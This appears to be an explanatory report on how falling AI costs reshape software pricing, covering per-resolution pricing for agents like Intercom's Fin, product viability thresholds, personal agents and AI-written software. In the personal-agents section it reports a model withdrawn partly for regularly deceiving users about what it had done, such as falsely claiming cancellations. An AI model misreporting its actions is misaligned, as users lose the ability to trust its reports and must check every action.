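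The number of cases the vendor can sell depends on how many each employee used to handle. If it was 200 a month, or about ten per working day, the agents take over 10,000 cases and the vendor breaks even. If the cases were more complicated and each employee handled only 100 a month, the agents resolve 5,000 and the vendor recovers half of what it lost.

The vendor needs even more cases to recover its profit if running the AI takes a larger share of revenue than running a seat did. At a gross margin of 80%, the 50 lost seats brought in $4,000 of gross profit. If the AI costs 20 cents per resolved case, the vendor keeps 30 cents per case and needs about 13,300 cases to replace that profit. If the cost falls to 2 cents, it needs about 8,300, so cheaper AI makes it easier for a vendor to survive the loss of seats.

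The customer could afford to pay much more than 50 cents. Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* estimates that a case handled by a person costs roughly $10 to $15, so 10,000 cases would cost at least $100,000 in labor. Competition between vendors limits the price more than the customer's savings do.

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, expected customers to need fewer seats when it launched its AI agent, Fin, in 2023. Its head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, says in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that a customer with 1,000 seats might eventually need only 200. Some customers found within months that they had bought too many seats and too few resolutions, and Intercom let them move money from seats to resolutions.

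### Two opposite effects of cheaper AI

Cheaper inference makes flat fees affordable for the vendor again. If a vendor sets aside $5 of each monthly seat fee for AI and a request costs 10 cents, the money covers 50 requests. After a 13-fold fall in cost, it covers 650, or about 30 per working day. Most people would type fewer than that, so metering them would hardly be worth the trouble. An agent that works through the night could still exceed that number, so flat fees suit assistants that answer people's questions better than they suit agents.

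But cheaper inference also makes charging per use more profitable. If the vendor sells the same request for a fixed 15 cents, its gross profit rises from 5 cents to just over 14 cents. The vendor keeps this gain until customers renegotiate or a rival undercuts its price. It would lose some of the gain if it returned to a flat fee.

A vendor can instead charge the cost of the model plus a markup, which passes each fall in cost on to the customer. Dave Lynch, Intercom's vice president of engineering, told Stripe that this approach forces a vendor to discuss its margin with customers. Outcome-based pricing, he said, makes that "a whole conversation that you eliminate, or at least delay." A customer who pays per resolution doesn't see the price of a token, so has less reason to ask for a discount when that price falls.

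### How Salesforce, Atlassian and monday.com charge

Salesforce, the largest of the three, sells its Agentforce agents in several ways. It was charging $2 per conversation when it added credits in May 2025, pricing an ordinary action, such as looking up an order, at $0.10 (Salesforce, 2025). Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* now also lists $2 per case resolved by its Help Agent, $125 per user per month for unmetered use by employees, and a $5 user license that requires credits on top.

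The bill for the same work can vary 10-fold depending on what the vendor charges for. In one of Salesforce's examples, a company gets 20 requests a day from customers asking where their orders are, and each request takes two actions. The table shows what this would cost at the other prices, assuming that the Help Agent could do the same job and would resolve 70% of requests.

| Way of charging | Calculation | Monthly bill |
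|---|---|---|
| Credits | 600 requests × 2 actions × $0.10 | $120 |
| Per conversation | 600 conversations × $2 | $1,200 |
| Per resolution | 420 resolved cases × $2 | $840 |

Credits suit short requests like this one. A conversation that needed 20 actions would cost $2 either way. The price in credits also excludes some charges that the price per resolution includes, such as those for the agent's searches of company data.

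The flat fee is $125 a month per employee, $120 more than the $5 license. That difference would buy 1,200 actions a month, or 60 per working day, but an employee in another of Salesforce's examples uses only nine a day. Part of the $125 pays for other AI features, but a vendor that offers both per-action and flat pricing also has a reason to set the flat fee high, because the heaviest users are the most likely to choose it.

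Salesforce's list price for an AI action has not fallen with the cost of AI. The company still charged $0.10 for a standard action in October 2026, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026). A fall of 47% a quarter would have cut the cost of a fixed level of AI performance more than 35-fold between May 2025 and October 2026. Salesforce's margin may not have grown nearly that much, because it may have moved to better models or made each action do more, and large customers may negotiate discounts.

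Agentforce has grown even though its price has held steady. Salesforce (2026) reported that Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current contracts, reached $1.2 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, up 205% from a year earlier.

Atlassian, which makes the project-management program Jira, is adding usage-based charges to its subscriptions. It announced on September 1 that most of these charges would start on December 3, 2026. According to Atlassian, they apply to credits for its AI assistant Rovo, steps in automated workflows, and requests that an AI agent resolves without human help. The company argues that the number of user licenses no longer reflects the value of software that can run whole workflows. Most paid plans include an allowance, and customers who need more can upgrade, buy credits in advance or pay as they go.

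The allowance can be small. *Atlassian pricing changes in 2026*, by the rival vendor Breeze, gives the example of a 25-person team that shares 625 credits, enough for 62 basic chat messages at ten credits each. Extra credits cost a cent each. If everyone sent one message per working day, the team would pay about $44 a month extra. At ten messages a day each, it would pay about $494 extra, or nearly $20 per person.

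Atlassian has kept some AI features free, including search and short summaries or rewrites within a document. It charges for longer conversations, AI-made slides and a coding agent. This fits the fall in AI costs, which has probably made simple features cheap enough to include in the seat price, although agents can still be expensive to run.

In May 2026, monday.com, which sells software for organizing teams' work, announced a similar mix of seats for people and credits for AI. Its management argues that the business can grow as AI does more of its customers' work, according to Frontier. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also described business applications as moving to "seats plus consumption," and the company said that nearly 60% of its service customers were buying usage-based credits, according to Nordqvist. Yet Microsoft had told Fortune in March that customers preferred per-user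 pricing. Customers may want a fixed price for their employees' access and accept usage-based pricing only for agents.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Goldman Sachs conference in September that she wanted enterprise customers to pay only for completed work, Roytburg reported. A price per finished job may appeal to OpenAI partly because it would not automatically fall with the price of tokens, but OpenAI would have to pay for its models' failed attempts.

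### Fin's price since 2023

Intercom has charged by result for its support agent, Fin, for longer than most vendors of such agents have. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, said in a 2025 interview summarized by TBPN Digest (2025) that Intercom deliberately took a loss at launch, charging $0.99 for each resolution when its own cost was about $1.20. Sacra instead reports that Fin started at $1.90 and that Intercom later cut the price to $0.99. McCabe's account is more likely to be right, because Tommy Bettles, Intercom's finance chief for planning, also told Chargebee, a billing-software company, that Fin lost money at first.

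The price of Intercom's Fin AI was $0.99 in both May 2025 (Poyar, 2025, *Intercom's decisive bet on AI*) and October 2026 (Featurebase, *How Much Does Intercom's Fin AI Cost?*). The average price per token that businesses paid on Ramp's platform fell 48% between late February and October 2026 alone.

Fin became profitable partly because it got better at its job. Intercom pays for AI in every conversation Fin joins but earns money only when Fin succeeds, so

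cost per resolution = cost per conversation ÷ share of conversations resolved

Poyar puts the success rate at about 25% at launch and 56% in May 2025. By March 2026 it had reached 67%, according to Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026). If the $1.20 included failed attempts, each conversation cost 30 cents at a 25% success rate. The table shows how a higher success rate and cheaper AI would each change Intercom's profit. The halved cost in the last column is an assumption, since Intercom doesn't publish its actual cost.

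| | At launch | More cases resolved | More cases resolved and AI cost halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share resolved | 25% | 67% | 67% |
| AI cost per conversation | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.15 |
| AI cost per resolution | $1.20 | $0.45 | $0.22 |
| Price per resolution | $0.99 | $0.99 | $0.99 |
| Gross profit per resolution | −$0.21 | $0.54 | $0.77 |

The higher success rate alone would have turned a loss of 21 cents into a profit of 54 cents. Bettles remembers a success rate in the 30s at launch, which would mean a higher starting cost per conversation and a smaller later profit. Intercom has also cut costs by sending easy questions to cheaper models and by training its own model, Apex, on 15 years of customer-service data. McCabe called margins "very, very healthy" in 2025 but gave no figure.

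Customers have gained from better AI, though not through a lower list price. The rise in Fin's resolution rate from 56% to 67% means it resolves 110 more cases for every 1,000 conversations. The customer pays Intercom about $109 more for these but avoids at least $1,100 of human work, by Sacra's estimate. Some customers pay less than the list price of $0.99 per resolution because Intercom gives discounts to startups, companies in lower-cost regions and those that make large commitments in advance.

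Rivals have started to undercut Fin. In April 2026, HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, changed the price of its support agent from $1 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. HubSpot says the agent resolves about 65% of interactions (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so 100 conversations that used to cost $100 would now cost about $32.50. Featurebase, another competitor, also advertises a price 50% below Fin's.

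Fin's list price was unchanged six months after HubSpot cut its own. Switching costs may keep customers from leaving, or customers may think Fin resolves enough extra cases to justify the price difference. Salesforce agreed in June to buy Fin's maker for about $3.6 billion. If the purchase goes through, Salesforce will own both Fin and a Help Agent that costs twice as much per resolved case, and the market will have one fewer independent seller.

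### What counts as a result

A price per result depends on how the vendor defines success. *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* reports Salesforce's rules, as explained by the company's Prasad Raje. A conversation counts as a success only if the customer and the AI agent each take part in at least two turns and the customer's final feedback is not explicitly negative. It must also end without a request for a human, unless the customer's feedback is explicitly positive.

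Under these rules, Salesforce counts a conversation as a success if the customer stops replying without giving feedback or asking for a person. It charges $2 once the session times out, which takes two hours for messages and ten minutes for voice. Raje acknowledged that the company can't tell why a customer closed the window. If a buyer disputes a charge, Salesforce can provide transcripts to show that it applied the rules correctly, but they won't show whether the customer's problem was solved.

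Fin has a similar rule. Stripe says Intercom charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, but Abbas (2026), writing for a competing vendor in *How Much Does Intercom Fin Cost in 2026?*, reports that Fin also charges when a customer doesn't reply for 24 hours. If Fin billed for 670 cases and 70 of those customers had given up, the buyer would pay $1.11 for each case that Fin solved.

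Vendors can also broaden the definition of a result. On March 12, 2026, Intercom began charging for "outcomes" instead of resolutions. An outcome includes some conversations that Fin hands to a person, if the customer set up the process that way. For example, Fin might collect the details of a disputed payment and leave the decision to an employee. Intercom argues that this work saves time and deserves payment. But a company with many such handoffs could pay more even if the price per outcome stayed at $0.99.

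### Buyers' objections to metering

Buyers mainly object to paying per result because they can't predict their bills. O'Reilly told Stripe that finance chiefs like per-user pricing because the cost is relatively fixed, and that the biggest challenge of charging per result is the loss of predictability and control. A Fin customer has to guess both how many people will contact it and how many of their problems Fin will solve. With the same number of conversations, the rise in Fin's resolution rate from 56% to 67% would have raised the bill by about 20%.

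Seasonal businesses have another problem if they must commit to a fixed number of resolutions each month. A tax firm might need 20,000 resolutions in April and 5,000 in every other month. If it committed to April's volume all year, it would pay for 240,000 resolutions and use 75,000. Intercom responded by selling annual buckets of resolutions, which customers can use at any time during the year. A bucket would cut this firm's yearly cost at list price from about $238,000 to $74,000. The firm would still have to estimate its yearly total, but Intercom applies the agreed discount to any extra resolutions instead of charging a penalty.

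Atlassian alerts administrators when a company has used 80% and 100% of its allowance and lets them cap or turn off extra use. However, extra use is on by default, so a company that ignores the settings may receive an unexpected bill. Tuvey (2026) complains more generally about unpredictable costs in *Why consumption pricing is breaking SaaS procurement*, an opinion article in TechRadar.

Meters also make it hard to compare vendors' prices because, as Frontier points out, a credit, an action and a resolution can each cover a different amount of work. To compare two products, a buyer would have to run the same real cases through both and add up the charges and the cost of employees who deal with the failures.

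Charging by use or result causes trouble for sellers too. Bettles says that Fin's finance team now uses machine learning to forecast revenue, because it can no longer rely on the number of seats sold. According to Growth Unhinged, a newsletter about software pricing, companies that charge by use or result complain that their revenue is hard to predict. Those that combine several pricing methods are generally the happiest, but they struggle to explain their prices to customers.

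Stripe's *Four trends reshaping how SaaS platforms compete in the AI era* draws on a survey of 200 leaders of software platforms about their plans for pricing, growth and keeping customers. Stripe concludes that AI is increasing competition and putting platforms under pressure. But Stripe sells usage-based billing, including a product called Metronome, so it benefits when vendors charge by usage. Metronome also sponsors Growth Unhinged. Because the survey was of sellers, it can't establish how many buyers would accept a variable bill. When Salesforce introduced credits in 2025, Sheryl Kingstone of the research firm 451 Research said that most businesses still preferred to buy licenses, although interest in paying for outcomes was growing.

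## Which software products become worth building

A vendor can't keep selling a product if each use costs more to provide than it is worth to the customer, however the vendor charges. Cheaper AI should therefore make some products profitable that would have lost money a year earlier. Even if capable models become affordable for everyday use, as TechSpot assumes, a product is worth building only if the other costs of using it are also low enough.

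### When one use pays for itself

A product is viable when

value of one use > AI cost + all other costs

The value is the most a customer would pay for that use, for instance because it saves labor. Other costs include hosting, checking the output, correcting mistakes and finding the customer. If they are close to zero and the AI cost falls 47% a quarter, the wait until a product becomes viable is

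waiting time in quarters = ln(AI cost / value) ÷ ln(1 / 0.53)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a use that costs $0.30, like the exam question in Roodman and Bye's example, and is worth one cent. The cost has to fall 30-fold, which takes

ln(30) ÷ ln(1 / 0.53) = 3.40 ÷ 0.635 ≈ 5.4 quarters

or about 16 months. At 32% a quarter, the rate Epoch found for older abilities, it takes 8.8 quarters.

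Other costs don't fall with AI prices, so the formula should use the value left after subtracting them. The table shows the wait for the same one-cent use.

| Other costs per use | Left to pay for AI | Wait at 47% a quarter | Wait at 32% a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 cent | 5.4 quarters | 8.8 quarters |
| 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents | 6.4 quarters | 10.6 quarters |
| 0.9 cents | 0.1 cents | 9.0 quarters | 14.8 quarters |
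| 5 cents | Nothing | Never | Never |

If each use of a product is worth one cent, other costs of half a cent per use delay the product by only about one quarter, because AI prices roughly halve in that time when they fall 47% per quarter. But if checking the output costs five cents, even free AI wouldn't make the product viable. Five cents pays for three seconds of work by an employee who earns $60 an hour, so having a person check each result would cost too much.

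The AI cost in the formula has to be an average that includes the expensive runs. An article from the business school IMD cites an April study of eight frontier models in which the same programming task used up to 30 times as many tokens on one run as on another. The models' predictions of their own token use were also too low. If a task normally costs 2 cents but one run in 20 costs 60 cents, the average is 4.9 cents. A vendor that charged 4 cents, based on a few typical runs, would lose money.

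A vendor must also recover the cost of building the product. Suppose the product cost $100,000 to build and customers pay the full cent for each of a million uses a month. With an AI cost of 0.9 cents per use, the vendor earns $1,000 a month and needs more than eight years to recover its investment. A year later, with AI costs falling at Epoch's average rate, it would earn about $9,300 a month and need 11 months. Vendors will probably wait to build until well after the threshold, especially if they expect rivals to push the price below a cent.

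### A million letters and one legal opinion

AI could plausibly read every document a company receives or draft a single legal opinion, but cheaper AI affects these two jobs very differently.

Suppose an insurer receives a million letters a year, and a model reading them all would find a problem worth $10 in one letter out of 500. Reading a letter is then worth 2 cents on average. The model flags 4,000 letters, half of them wrongly, and an employee spends $1 worth of time on each flagged letter, which comes to 0.4 cents per letter received. For the legal opinion, suppose a client pays $2,000 and a lawyer spends three hours checking the draft at $200 an hour.

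| | Reading one letter | Drafting one legal opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $0.02 | $2,000 |
| AI cost now | $0.30 | $20 |
| Checking | $0.004 | $600 |
| Total cost now | $0.304 | $620 |
| Total cost after a year at 47% a quarter | $0.028 | $602 |
| Viable | After 4.6 quarters | Already |

The legal opinion is worth producing even before AI prices fall, and a year of falling prices cuts its cost by only 3%. A more reliable model that reduced the lawyer's checking from three hours to one would save $400, 20 times the saving if the AI were free. For the letters, the insurer does the job only if AI is cheap enough.

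Cheaper AI therefore most benefits products with very many uses, each worth little. These products also need to tolerate mistakes. If the model misses a tenth of the problem letters, the insurer still finds $18,000 of the $20,000 worth of problems, whereas a single missed precedent could make the legal opinion worthless. The checking also has to be mostly automatic. The insurer can afford its employee because the model flags only 0.4% of the letters. Software can also do some checks itself, for instance by adding up the lines of an invoice or running a program's tests.

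If a product can tolerate mistakes, its vendor can use a smaller model, which can save more than waiting for prices to fall. A 5,000-word document is about 6,700 tokens. Reading a million of them, with a 100-token answer for each and no long reasoning, costs about $72,000 at GPT-6 Astra's list price and $720 at GPT-6 Luna's. At Epoch's average rate, prices would have to fall for more than seven quarters to save as much without changing models.

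*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, describes a real job of this kind. The company wanted to measure how often researchers reuse datasets from a public archive, which meant having a model read about 10,000 papers. In August this cost a little over $100 with a model as capable as the best ones in the spring. At March prices it would have cost several thousand dollars. The lower price let the company cover every paper instead of a sample.

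In this case, a fall from perhaps 30 cents to one cent took about five months, while Epoch's average rate implies 16. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, as this one was in the spring. The company also found that the price of one level of performance on Artificial Analysis' index had dropped from $1.22 to $0.022 a task in under six months. A vendor that relied on the average rate would have expected this project to become affordable about a year later than it did.

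TechSpot's premise fits such work well if "capable" means as good as the best models of several months ago. Gartner argues that cheaper tokens won't make frontier intelligence available to everyone, since the most advanced work needs many more of them. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* compares AI with broadband, where cheaper basic connections widened access more than faster premium ones did. Both can be right, because an insurer's letters probably don't need the newest model, just as most people never needed the fastest connection.

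### What cheap models and support teams show

*Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) uses about six weeks of daily data from OpenRouter to examine which models customers use. Roughly 80% of tokens went to models priced under $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% went to models priced at $5 or more. Total use grew by about 68% in five weeks, to 124 trillion tokens a week.

Selland also sorts the same tokens by output price. By that measure, only 57% went to models charging under $1 per million output tokens, and 10.5% went to models charging above $5. The input price matters more for reading letters, because the model receives a long text and returns a short answer. The output price is a better guide to the bill for agents and reasoning models that generate a lot of text.

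Price cuts can also make it look as if customers are moving to cheaper models when they aren't. Selland first thought that use of expensive models was collapsing, but then found that one developer had cut a model's input price from $5 to $2 in August, which moved 1.64 trillion tokens a week out of the expensive group. With that model's price held constant, use of expensive models rose 2%. Customers were switching to cheaper models mainly from the middle of the price range.

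Selland concluded that whether the best models have become better than most customers need can't be determined from the data, which show the models customers choose and not the ones their work requires. A company may pay for an expensive model out of caution, or use a cheap one that does a poor job. He proposes running real tasks, such as pulling figures out of documents, through models of increasing price and recording the cheapest that reaches a pass mark set in advance. A vendor needs the same test before it can use the threshold formula, because the relevant AI cost is that of the cheapest model good enough for its product.

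Spending by customer support teams is a clearer sign that companies are finding new uses for AI. According to Kharazian, these teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. Total AI spending on the platform grew by nearly half over those months. If the spending assigned to departments grew at the same rate, support teams' spending rose more than 20-fold.

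Customer support meets the conditions fairly well. A company answers thousands of similar questions, many of them easy, and can pass the hard ones to an employee. But the price of AI doesn't explain why spending took off in the summer of 2026. Even in 2023, a case resolved by Intercom's AI agent cost far less than one handled by a person, so AI agents had already been cheap enough for three years. They now resolve many more cases than they did then, which is at least as likely as lower prices to be the reason companies adopt them.

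The increase may also come from just a few companies, because AI spending on Ramp is so concentrated that a few large support departments could raise the total. Kharazian says only that support teams are "possibly" using the models for customer service chatbots, and that their spending hasn't grown as fast as engineering's did early in the year.

Engineering still accounted for 72% of classified spending in October. Programming meets the checking condition, because tests can catch many mistakes automatically, but it is not a low-value use. Companies were paying for AI programming tools well before the 2026 price cuts.

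Spending data are also a poor way to find the products that cheap AI makes possible, because even heavy use can involve little spending. At $0.0004 a use, AI would cost $40,000 a month for a product with 100 million monthly uses, about as much as the heaviest-spending companies on Ramp spend on AI for four employees.

### Personal agents

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots are a test of everyday consumer use. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases for their users. They launched in September, only on the $100-a-month ChatGPT plan. OpenAI added them to the $20 plan on December 2 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A month earlier, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business had told Fortune that reaching a mass audience would take a breakthrough in computing efficiency, which OpenAI now says it has made.

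The company had begun sending some tasks to cheaper models than GPT-6 Astra. It says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as Astra on its own test of everyday errands, such as booking classes and ordering groceries, which is close to the ratio Artificial Analysis measured on its index. The subscription price fell fivefold, from $100 to $20, while the cost of some tasks fell sevenfold. Serving a $20 subscriber could therefore use up a smaller share of the fee than serving a $100 subscriber did before, if both used Dots the same amount.

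The budget is still tight. If OpenAI set aside $10 of the monthly fee for Dots and a user gave them ten tasks a day, it could spend about 3 cents on each task. A demanding task in Artificial Analysis' November tests cost $6.24 on GPT-6 Astra. At a seventh of that price, $10 would pay for 11 such tasks a month. Dots can fit the $20 plan only if most errands are much simpler than those tasks or most subscribers use Dots lightly.

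Many of the errands resemble the insurer's letters. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that notices a $300 price drop on a television the user just bought and, with the user's approval, requests a refund. If daily checks of prices and bills led to one such refund a year, each check would be worth about 82 cents on average. Few people would do this by hand every day, but with an agent, the user only has to look at the rare check that finds something.

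OpenAI may also be accepting losses to attract users. Forlini reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year. Business teams can try Dots at no extra cost until January 13, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told her that OpenAI first limited the agents to the $100 plan partly to see how people used them, so cost wasn't the only reason for the delay.

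Meta's competing agent, Muse, is free for most users. According to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026), more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up within about six weeks of its September 8 launch. A quarter of them used it daily, most often for shopping, and the average purchase was over $200.

A product can earn enough from an occasional valuable use to give away many small ones. Meta, for example, plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. At a hypothetical fee of 2%, a $200 purchase would bring in $4. If a user gave Muse 30 tasks a month and one led to such a purchase, the fee would cover about 13 cents of AI costs per task.

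Muse doesn't yet show that this works. So far, its rapid spread is better evidence that people want a free agent than that one is cheap to provide. Сизов (2026) reported in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said Muse would need a great deal of computing power in the near term but expected its cost efficiency to improve more than 10-fold. He expects it to become profitable once it is large enough.

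### Why most companies still use little AI

The median firm on Ramp spends about $16 per employee a month on AI, less than the price of a $20 subscription. A small bill doesn't necessarily mean little use, because $16 pays for 40,000 questions at $0.0004 each.

According to Kharazian, firms in the top 10% spend $801 per employee on AI, about 49 times as much as the median firm, and those in the top 1% spend far more. Large buyers may get discounts, but all of these companies can buy the same models at similar prices, so price can't explain most of the gap. The top 1% are largely venture-funded businesses in technology, finance and technical services, whose employees do more of the work that AI already does well.

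Kharazian interprets the weekend drop in business use as evidence that agents do little work by themselves. Agents that worked at a steady pace all week would use a seventh of their tokens, or 14.3%, on Sunday. Sunday's share of all AI use in the third quarter was 6.3%. Such agents could therefore account for at most 6.3 ÷ 14.3 = 44% of the total, which assumes that employees used no AI on Sundays. The true figure is probably far lower, because some employees do work on Sundays.

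But some automated work also slows or stops at weekends. An agent that reads invoices has few to process on a Sunday if suppliers send them on weekdays, and one that answers business customers gets fewer questions. The weekend figures are therefore stronger evidence against heavy use of software-writing agents that run nonstop than against heavy use of the high-volume products that gain most from cheap AI. Sunday use can also grow while its share of total use falls. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, it grew if total use rose by more than 56%, which it almost certainly did.

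Computing power doesn't seem to be limiting the number of agents. Stewart cites an Epoch estimate whose upper bound is that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. For agents that act on someone's behalf, mistakes are often a bigger obstacle than the AI bill. Suppose an agent saves its user $3 worth of time on a purchase and uses 10 cents of AI. If 2% of its purchases are wrong and each costs $100 to fix, mistakes cost an average of $2 per purchase, which leaves a benefit of 90 cents. Free AI would raise the benefit to $1, while halving the error rate would raise it to $1.90.

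One way to catch mistakes is to ask the user to approve each purchase, as ChatGPT's payment feature does. In this example, the half minute that takes costs only 15 cents of the user's time. But if an agent makes hundreds of small decisions a day, approving them all would take more time than the agent saves.

Users can't rely on approval if the agent misreports what it has done. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, says OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. If an agent might falsely claim to have canceled a subscription, its user has to check every cancellation, and a lower token price doesn't reduce that work. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, a reader named Mira called the full cost of completed, checked work the "price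 of trust" and expected it to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Nobody has yet measured that cost the way Epoch measured the cost of test answers.

In *tokens too cheap to meter*, the blogger jyn (2026) predicts that quality and access will soon limit AI use more than the number of tokens does. For new companies, access to customers can be the harder problem. If a startup spends $30 on advertising to win a customer who uses a feature 1,000 times, and each use is worth one cent, advertising alone costs 3 cents per use. An established vendor can add the same feature to a product its customers already have. Many low-value uses will therefore probably become features of existing products rather than new products.

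Even with its enormous audience, Meta needs other companies to cooperate. It is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for how consumers' agents deal with businesses' agents. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects uneven adoption because some businesses don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers. Muse could lose sales at those businesses no matter how little it costs to run.

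## New competitors and customers who write their own software

A company that sells ordinary payroll software saves nothing when tokens get cheaper. It could still lose customers if AI lets a rival write a payroll system cheaply, or if employers start writing their own. TechSpot's headline about the "entire software market" depends on an argument of this kind, which has four premises:

1. Writing software with AI keeps getting cheaper.
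2. New companies therefore need less money to enter a software market.
3. Rival products multiply, and so do tools that customers build for themselves.
4. Established vendors lose customers or have to cut their prices.

Each premise could be true without the next one being true. For example, a startup might copy a payroll system cheaply but find that no employer trusts it to handle salaries.

### What AI-written software cost in 2026

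The most detailed example is GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where programmers store and share code. In 2026 it moved the program that runs its Copilot agents to another programming language, Rust. Toub (2026), the engineer who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. He produced over 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that this took around $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his own time. Toub estimates that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents.

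If that team had six engineers who each cost $200,000 a year, the job would have cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. The AI bill was 5% to 10% of that, but it leaves out other people's work. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that Toub's teammates built the connections to other programs and reviewed the changes. Nobody read every line. The team made the changes in 128 batches and checked them with automated tests as well as human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). At the same salary, five colleagues working on the project for a month each would add about $83,000.

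According to Willison (2026), Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents for each of the 535,000 lines he translated. GitHub's new code cost 15 cents per line. Anthropic owns Bun, so the actual cost of the rewrite may have been lower.

Both projects translated a program that already worked, so the agents could check the new version against the old one. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. A new product has no earlier version to check against. Engineer's Codex notes that nobody can automatically check how an interface should feel or whether a feature should exist. Even in a rewrite, agents tend to miss behavior of the old program that nobody wrote down.

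Automatic checking also helps explain AI's success at rebuilding the source code of old video games, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*. This work used to be extremely slow and difficult, but *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported that by October 2026 AI had made it so easy that a hobbyist community shut down. The evidence that software has become cheap to write is therefore strongest for copies of existing programs. That should worry vendors, although a competitor who copies their products usually has neither their source code nor their tests.

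### Free imitations of Photoshop and Office

Brandon Thomas, a developer who objected to Adobe's cancellation fees, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to write free imitations of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Premiere and Acrobat Pro (TechSpot, *Software is over*). His project, ArtCraft, has since taken on Microsoft Office as well (Harper, 2026, *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office*).

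Koebler describes AI-written copies of Adobe and Microsoft products as mostly functional, but early users of ArtCraft had trouble with basic features. In *Software is over*, Downes (2026) describes trying the imitation of Lightroom, Adobe's program for editing and organizing photos. It couldn't import the raw files from his camera, so he had to edit the JPG versions, which he didn't consider a real substitute. Thomas first promised to match Adobe completely within a month, but later said it would take months. Downes thought it might take a year.

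A complete copy still might not take many of Adobe's customers. Adobe still sells subscriptions even though Photoshop already has free alternatives such as GIMP, Krita and Photopea. The seven imitations also need maintenance, which Thomas plans to pay for partly from a separate business that sells tokens for AI image and video models. A professional who switched would therefore depend on that business doing well. Adobe might also sue if the copies resemble its products too closely.

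Established companies can use cheap programming too. Engineer's Codex reports that six engineers rebuilt Shopify's Shop app in 12 weeks, and that X rewrote its website in under six months with help from agents. If AI cuts everyone's programming costs by the same proportion, a new company needs less money to start, but its established rival can also add features more cheaply and already has customers to sell them to.

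### How many companies build instead of buying

In a McKinsey survey published in August, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). CIO Dive reports that more than 1,700 people took part. A company that skipped one reporting feature counts the same as one that replaced its accounting system. Deciding not to buy something new also leaves existing contracts in place.

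Only about 20% of respondents said their organizations were using coding agents at scale, so at least 12 percentage points of the 32% come from organizations that use them on a small scale or not at all. This suggests that many of the replacements were small.

Other surveys also find that companies are building more software, though it does not always replace a vendor's product. EY (2026) polled at least 500 senior American decision-makers and found that many were developing custom software in-house. *瑞银企业调研*, by 赵, describes an August UBS survey in which companies generally preferred to build their core AI systems themselves. They had little interest in buying the AI features of large software vendors, while small new companies such as CodeRabbit were winning some business. This supports the premise about new competitors, but a company that builds its own AI system may still buy its payroll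 software.

Small businesses have less to replace and can move faster. PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps* (2026) describes five startups that dropped software contracts for apps they had built with AI. Emergent (2026), which sells an AI tool for building apps, reports that a third of small business owners had built software for problems that no existing product addressed. They previously could not afford custom software, for which the median quote was $20,000. Emergent has an interest in this finding, and its survey included only 300 interviews. Even if the figure is right, vendors lost no sales to this software, because they had no product that did the same job.

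Budgets also suggest that companies have replaced little of their existing software so far. According to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates that enterprises will spend $176.8 billion on deploying AI in 2026, up from $33 billion in 2025. Only 22% of this, about $39 billion, comes from software budgets, and some of that probably goes to established vendors for their AI features. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and benefits if people believe that AI is opening up new markets.

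Renewal rates would test the fourth premise more directly than surveys do, because they show whether existing customers keep paying. Revenue is a less precise test, because sales to new customers can hide some departures. Still, in the second quarter of 2026, Figma's revenue grew 48% and Shopify's subscription revenue grew 22%, and such growth would be hard to sustain if many customers were leaving.

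### Why a company might keep paying its vendor

Suppose a company pays $30 a month for each of 100 seats, or $36,000 a year. To replace the product, it spends $10,000 on AI and $10,000 on employees' time. Switching costs add another $45,000, as in the earlier example of a company changing vendors. An employee who earns $60 an hour then spends one day a week on upkeep, which costs about $25,000 a year.

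| | Cost of replacing the product | Saved each year afterwards | Years to pay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $65,000 | $11,000 | 5.9 |
| AI becomes 13 times cheaper | $55,800 | $11,000 | 5.1 |
| Switching costs halve | $42,500 | $11,000 | 3.9 |
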